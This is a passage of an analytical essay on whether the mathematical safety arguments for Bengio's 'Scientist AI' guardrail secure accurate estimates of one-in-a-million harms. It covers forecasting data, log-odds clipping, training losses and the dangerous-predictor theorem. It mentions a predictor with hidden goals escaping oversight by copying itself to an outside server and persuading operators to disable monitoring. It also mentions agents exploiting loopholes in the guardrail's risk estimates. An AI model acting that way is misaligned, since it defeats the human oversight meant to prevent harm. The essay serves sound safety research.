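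The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the flaw term falls to a millionth of h. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the flaw term is only ten times smaller than with one argument. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. The third was that even if both failed, the long lives of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

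### Forecasters of extinction

Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from component failure rates, so researchers ask people to estimate it. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest exercise of this kind, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions, and 89 experts forecast catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert put it at 6 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

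The additive gap between the two groups' estimates on AI is less than three percentage points, which would count as close agreement on an ordinary question. In relative terms, though, after months of discussion between well-informed people, the two groups were still further apart than the 1975 reactor study's estimate was from the record.

The format of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public by the Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of several percent, while those who answered in odds and saw examples of rare events for comparison gave a median below one in a million. Neither format is obviously neutral, since percentages discourage very small answers and the examples may encourage them. Most people probably have no settled estimate of the risk before they are asked.

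The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's nearer-term questions, which had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This gives no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimates, and it couldn't have revealed a relative error on very rare events. If all 38 questions had concerned one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of the events would have happened, and the results would not have distinguished a forecaster whose estimates were all ten times too low from one who was exactly right.

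### Language models

Researchers can measure a language model's errors on rare text directly if they know the true probabilities. LeBrun and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, sampled training text from artificial languages in which they could calculate the probability of every sequence. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on this text and compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones. Both types of network systematically underestimated the probability of sequences drawn from the language, and by more for rarer sequences. They assigned the missing probability to ill-formed sequences that the language would hardly ever produce.

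Part of this result is unavoidable, because any imperfect model has a KL divergence above zero and so, on the log scale, underestimates the probabilities of the language's own sequences on average. The growth of the error with rarity is more informative, because it is evidence against a network's relative error being about the same size on common and rare questions. But long sequences tend to be rarer than short ones, and small errors multiply along them. If a network gives each of 100 tokens 95 percent of its true probability, it underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about 170.

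The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is also different from a forecast that the sentence will come true. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of language models with human forecasters, tests forecasts of real events, but it ranks forecasters by a version of the Brier score. Relative errors on rare events barely change that score, so a model whose one-in-a-million estimates were all ten times too low would not drop noticeably in the ranking.

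None of these records tests calibration near one in a million, either for people or for language models. Wu and Hilton checked estimates in that range, but only for the outputs of small networks that they could run billions of times. Testing such estimates for real events would require about ten million forecasts with known outcomes. Asking a model about events whose probability is easy to calculate would be simpler. For example, the chance of 20 heads in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. But a model could answer all such questions correctly by multiplying and still be unable to estimate how often a new kind of action leads to disaster.

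## Do the published safety arguments for Scientist AI secure accuracy at such thresholds?

Two papers led by Bengio give the mathematical case for using Scientist AI as a guardrail, but neither shows that a trained network would estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to within a small factor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, assumes that continued training makes the additive error arbitrarily small, but its guardrail depends on ratios. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, from 2024, takes the Bayesian posterior as given.

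### What the accuracy argument assumes

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the additive error |q − p| between the network's estimate q and the posterior probability p is below some limit ε on nearly all deployment queries. As training continues, both ε and the share of exceptions shrink towards zero.

From this they prove a property called epistemic caution. A predictor fails at level ρ if its estimate is below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or if it makes the mirror-image mistake near certainty. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, for example, it fails if it estimates less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a harm whose posterior probability is above 10⁻⁶. Avoiding such failures is close to what a guardrail needs, since any risk above the threshold would then get an estimate of at least half the threshold.

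In the proof, every failure involves an additive error above ρ/2, so once ε is below ρ/2, failures can occur only among the exceptions. For a one-in-a-million threshold, ε must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Bengio and colleagues describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic and give no rate at which ε shrinks. If training stops when ε is 0.001, the proof covers only values of ρ above 0.002, which is 2,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

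With unlimited training, the distinction between additive and relative error disappears, because an additive error that tends to zero eventually becomes a tiny fraction of any fixed posterior probability above zero. But this takes longer for rarer events, so a network whose training has stopped can still be wrong by a large factor on sufficiently rare ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any such network may be overconfident on some queries. If 99.9 percent of a billion daily queries meet the error limit, a million do not, and the assumption does not limit the size of the errors on those.

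In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues note that a conditional probability becomes undefined when its premise has a probability of effectively zero, and suggest that the guardrail reject queries whose premise is too improbable. But a fully described everyday situation can have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so a fixed cut-off would have to be at least that low to let ordinary queries through.

### A guardrail that compares log-odds

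The guardrail in the 2026 paper estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. The paper also uses log-odds to define a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, according to the posterior, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a set limit, compared with never answering.

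Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 10⁻⁶ if the system withholds an answer and 10⁻⁵ if it releases it. The log-odds rise by 2.30. An additive error of 10⁻⁵ is enough to mask that rise, or to produce an apparent rise when releasing the answer makes no difference.

| Case | Posterior, withheld → released | Estimate, withheld → released | True rise | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rise | 10⁻⁶ → 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ → 10⁻⁶ | 2.30 | 0 |
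| Invented rise | 10⁻⁶ → 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.40 |

To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues first clip the probabilities, replacing any value below a small number c with c and any value above 1 − c with 1 − c. They don't specify c. Clipping makes it possible to convert additive accuracy into accuracy in log-odds. The slope of the log-odds at p is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is never more than 1/[c(1 − c)] within the clipped range. If both estimates have an additive error of at most ε, the error in the rise is therefore at most

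2ε/[c(1 − c)].

To keep this below 0.1, ε has to be below about c/20. With ε = 0.001, c would have to be about 0.02, and the guardrail would treat one in a billion and one in a hundred as the same risk. With c = 10⁻⁶, ε would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The designers have to either use a clip that removes the differences they care about or keep additive errors extremely small.

The definition of danger uses the same clip. With c = 0.02, a predictor that raised the probability of catastrophe from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 would not count as dangerous, because the clip turns both figures into 0.02.

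Clipping can also give the guardrail an absolute threshold. When the risk of withholding an answer is below c, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing it with c × e^α. Setting c to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and α to ln 2 makes this threshold one in a million. But when the risk of withholding is higher, the same rule permits much larger absolute increases. For example, it would pass an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.0019, an increase 900 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

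Many small rises in the log-odds of harm can add up to a large one over a deployment. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the overall limit among a bounded number of releases, but leave it to developers to establish how the rises combine. If they add up, a total limit of 0.69 over 1,000 releases allows a rise of 0.00069 for each. The guardrail would have to detect a change of 0.07 percent in the odds of harm, which at a background risk of one in a million requires an additive error below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Unlike dividing a limit on absolute risk, dividing a limit on log-odds increases the relative accuracy needed, because the permitted rise shrinks while the background risk stays the same.

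### Asking about the threshold directly

Relative accuracy may not be necessary. The prior and the data determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below one in a million" is true. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can put such statements to the predictor, and that with unlimited computation it would classify them correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold. The ideal answer is 0 or 1, so an additive error of 0.001 seems harmless.

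But a predictor with limited computation will often give an answer in between. Suppose it assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the risk being below the threshold, and the risk would otherwise be 1 percent. The 0.1 percent chance that the risk is above the threshold then contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ to the probability of harm, ten times the threshold. The guardrail therefore needs an estimate of that chance that is accurate to within a small factor, which again means estimating the probability of a rare event. The indirect question works better if the risk, when above the threshold, would be only slightly above it.

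The predictor can also refine an estimate by averaging over possible explanations. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a query. The predictor samples whether each statement is true, estimates the harm accordingly, and averages the results over several samples. In the earlier two-theory example, the alarming theory has a posterior weight of 0.001. Even if the Explainer proposes that theory every time, the predictor samples it as true only once in a thousand times on average. If the predictor takes a hundred samples, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them treats the theory as true, and the average is then 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻³. Developers could instead calculate the harm with the statement true and with it false, and weight the two results. That takes two calculations for one statement, but about a million to cover every combination of twenty statements.

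### What the training objective determines

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when every estimate equals the posterior. Squared error and excess log loss both meet this requirement, but they penalise errors on rare events very differently. The requirement therefore determines the estimates only at zero loss, which no practical network will reach.

The safety arguments also require that harm queries have at least a minimum share s of the weight in training. No query can have a negative loss, so the average loss on harm queries is at most the total loss divided by s. If s is 0.1 and the total excess log loss is 0.01 nats, the average is at most 0.1 nats. Underestimating a risk of 10⁻³ as 10⁻⁷ adds only 0.0082 nats, so the predictor could make this error on every harm query and stay within that bound.

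With this share, the total loss must be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats for the general error budget to guarantee that at most 1 percent of harm queries get tenfold underestimates at 10⁻⁵. That limit is about 700,000 times smaller than 0.01 nats.

A loss that penalises relative error would fit the guardrail better. Itakura–Saito loss does this without distorting the estimates, because it is a proper scoring rule. Doubling the weight of harmful outcomes in log loss would distort them, changing the best answer from p to 2p/(1 + p), which is nearly twice as high for a rare event. It would also conflict with the aim of training a predictor that has no preferences, since Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, that a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially double the weight of one class.

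Such a loss also appears compatible with consequence invariance, the requirement that training must not favour some future outcomes over others. Roughly, if we swap future outcomes that are equally likely under the prior and make the matching swap in the predictor, the training loss should stay the same. The posterior already has this symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues require it of the mix of training queries. A loss calculated only from p and q would preserve it. The framework therefore seems to allow a better objective, but training with one would need harmful examples, which the framework doesn't supply.

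### Danger as a coordinated pattern

Bengio and colleagues reply that their safety argument doesn't depend on every estimate being accurate. It addresses the risk that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. The harms they consider require either very large errors or many wrong safety judgements that support one another. One such harm is a system escaping human oversight by copying itself to an outside server and persuading its operators to disable monitoring.

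The published safety arguments explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, also says that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. This limit is reasonable for an argument about hidden goals, but it leaves out the running example, in which a single underestimate allows a catastrophe.

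The main theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous fraction of each band by at most C, so afterwards that fraction is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

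Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R should be small with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figures illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

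An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, which treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and that harm requires 1 percent of the squared error to fall in a particular 100 of them. Those 100 would receive 0.01 percent on average, and by the appendix's formula, the chance that their share reaches 1 percent is less than 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

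The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training could make dangerous predictors more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the slope of the loss.

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim. The bands that matter most are also hard to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics.

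### Does one shared bias count as coordinated?

Suppose all of a predictor's estimates for rare harms are ten times too low. Whether a predictor is dangerous is defined only by the effect of deploying it, so this shared bias makes it dangerous if it raises the risk enough, whether or not anything like a goal caused the bias. Bengio and colleagues accept this for systematic misreadings of language. They write that a misreading aligned with the harm would make a predictor dangerous, and that such predictors must therefore be rare.

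But the argument for rarity measures coordination by how many independent errors have to occur together, and a single bias can produce 10,000 underestimates at once. If one predictor in 1,000 has a bias that causes all the chatbot guardrail's errors, R is at least 0.001, and multiplying 10,000 small probabilities is not valid.

Whether a bias gets past the guardrail depends on its form. The table shows three forms of bias, using the example of an answer that raises the posterior probability of harm from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

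| Shared error | Estimate if withheld | Estimate if released | Estimated rise | With a clip at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All estimates ten times too low | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.30 | 0 |
| Rises in log-odds halved | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Route to harm overlooked | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |

A uniform tenfold bias cancels when the guardrail subtracts one log-odds from the other, which is an advantage of comparing releasing with withholding. The bias does not cancel if the clip changes one of the estimates or if the guardrail uses an absolute threshold. With an absolute limit of one in a million, a tenfold underestimate would allow risks of up to almost 10⁻⁵.

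Overlooking a route to harm is worse, because it affects only one of the two estimates. If the harm can happen only when the system releases its answer, the estimate for releasing it is too low, while the estimate for withholding it is correct. The network that missed the alarming theory made this kind of error.

The geometric argument is also weakest for rare events. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the relevant errors lie along "flat" directions, in which large changes barely affect the loss. For the same increase in log loss, a small error in the log-odds can be 500 times as large at a probability of one in a million as at one half. Underestimates of rare harms therefore lie along some of the flattest directions. Penalising relative error in training would remove much of this problem.

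Training could also make a shared bias more common without rewarding harm. If the data contain no examples of some type of catastrophe, ordinary log loss on those data pushes the estimates for it towards zero in every training run. Suppose that one in a million random predictors in a band has the resulting bias, but half of the trained ones do. Then C is at least 500,000, and the theorem can't give a bound below 0.5. An objective that measured the distance to the posterior would penalise the bias, though only slightly if it were based on log loss. LeBrun and colleagues found that networks underestimated rarer sequences of text by larger factors, which makes a shared bias plausible, although they studied the probabilities of text rather than of harms.

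Another AI system can coordinate the effects of the predictor's errors even if the errors themselves are random. An agent that submits many plans will tend to get approval for those whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries and agents built on the predictor to future work.

### The earlier paper's cautious bound

The 2024 paper's cautious bound, in the version described earlier, maximises the product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need this assumption. It works as follows:

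1. List the theories in order of posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction f of the running total, including its own weight.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

If f is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory's weight therefore probably stays above δ times its prior weight, and so above f, which is enough to keep it on the list.

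The guarantee becomes very demanding at a one-in-a-million threshold. With δ = 0.01, the bound could have a 1 percent chance of failing at some point, far larger than the risk it is meant to exclude. If the designers choose δ = 10⁻⁶ and the true theory has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, f must be below 10⁻¹². A theory with about a trillionth of the total weight could then block an action, so the guardrail would need to estimate such weights to within a small factor. The method thus needs relative accuracy for the weights of theories as well as for the harm each predicts. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this list of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

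They tested several guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that match a hidden list. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but a reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends it. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the program can calculate the posterior exactly.

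Over 10,000 games, the cautious guardrail with f close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With f close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, large values of f usually gave underestimates. With the ordinary posterior average, there were no explosions at strict thresholds. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list had a high explosion rate when it allowed risks of up to 10 percent per action, since 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing an explosion.

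These results illustrate the trade-off between caution and usefulness, but at much higher risks than one in a million. If every action in all 10,000 games had carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of no explosion would have been 78 percent. The experiment also used an exact posterior, so it did not include the errors of a trained network.

The cautious rule, which selects the theory with the highest weight times harm, can tolerate some of those errors. In the two-theory example, the posterior average stays above the one-in-a-million threshold if the network underestimates the alarming theory's weight by a factor of up to about 1,100. The cautious rule tolerates a factor of almost 10,000, because it selects the alarming theory as long as the estimated weight is above about 10⁻⁷. Below that weight, it selects the benign theory and the guardrail allows the action. An additive error of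 0.001 in the weight is enough to cause this.

The paper doesn't explain how to get a network that accurate. In a note introducing a summary of the work by Bengio and colleagues, co-author Matt MacDermott agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The summary also raises the question of how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

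*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its policy on AI-written text, criticises the bound for requiring the true theory to be among those considered. According to the post, checking this condition for a system that acts in the open world would amount to solving the original safety problem, and if the condition fails, the guarantee fails completely. The post is a weak source, but the bound does depend on this condition, as Bengio and colleagues openly state.

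One answer is to consider every theory that a computer program can express, and the 2026 paper's set of theories is nearly that broad. But a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit gives a 1,000-bit theory a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The cautious list would reliably include such a theory only if f were even smaller, and any of an enormous number of far-fetched theories could then block an action.

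The post also omits a partial fallback. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior can instead concentrate on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. But a theory that gives a harm a probability of 10⁻⁶ when the true probability is 10⁻⁵ adds only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats per observation to this divergence. A rival that gets the harm's probability right but adds 10⁻⁴ nats through errors on everyday events would fit worse, so with enough data the posterior would favour the theory that underestimates the harm tenfold.
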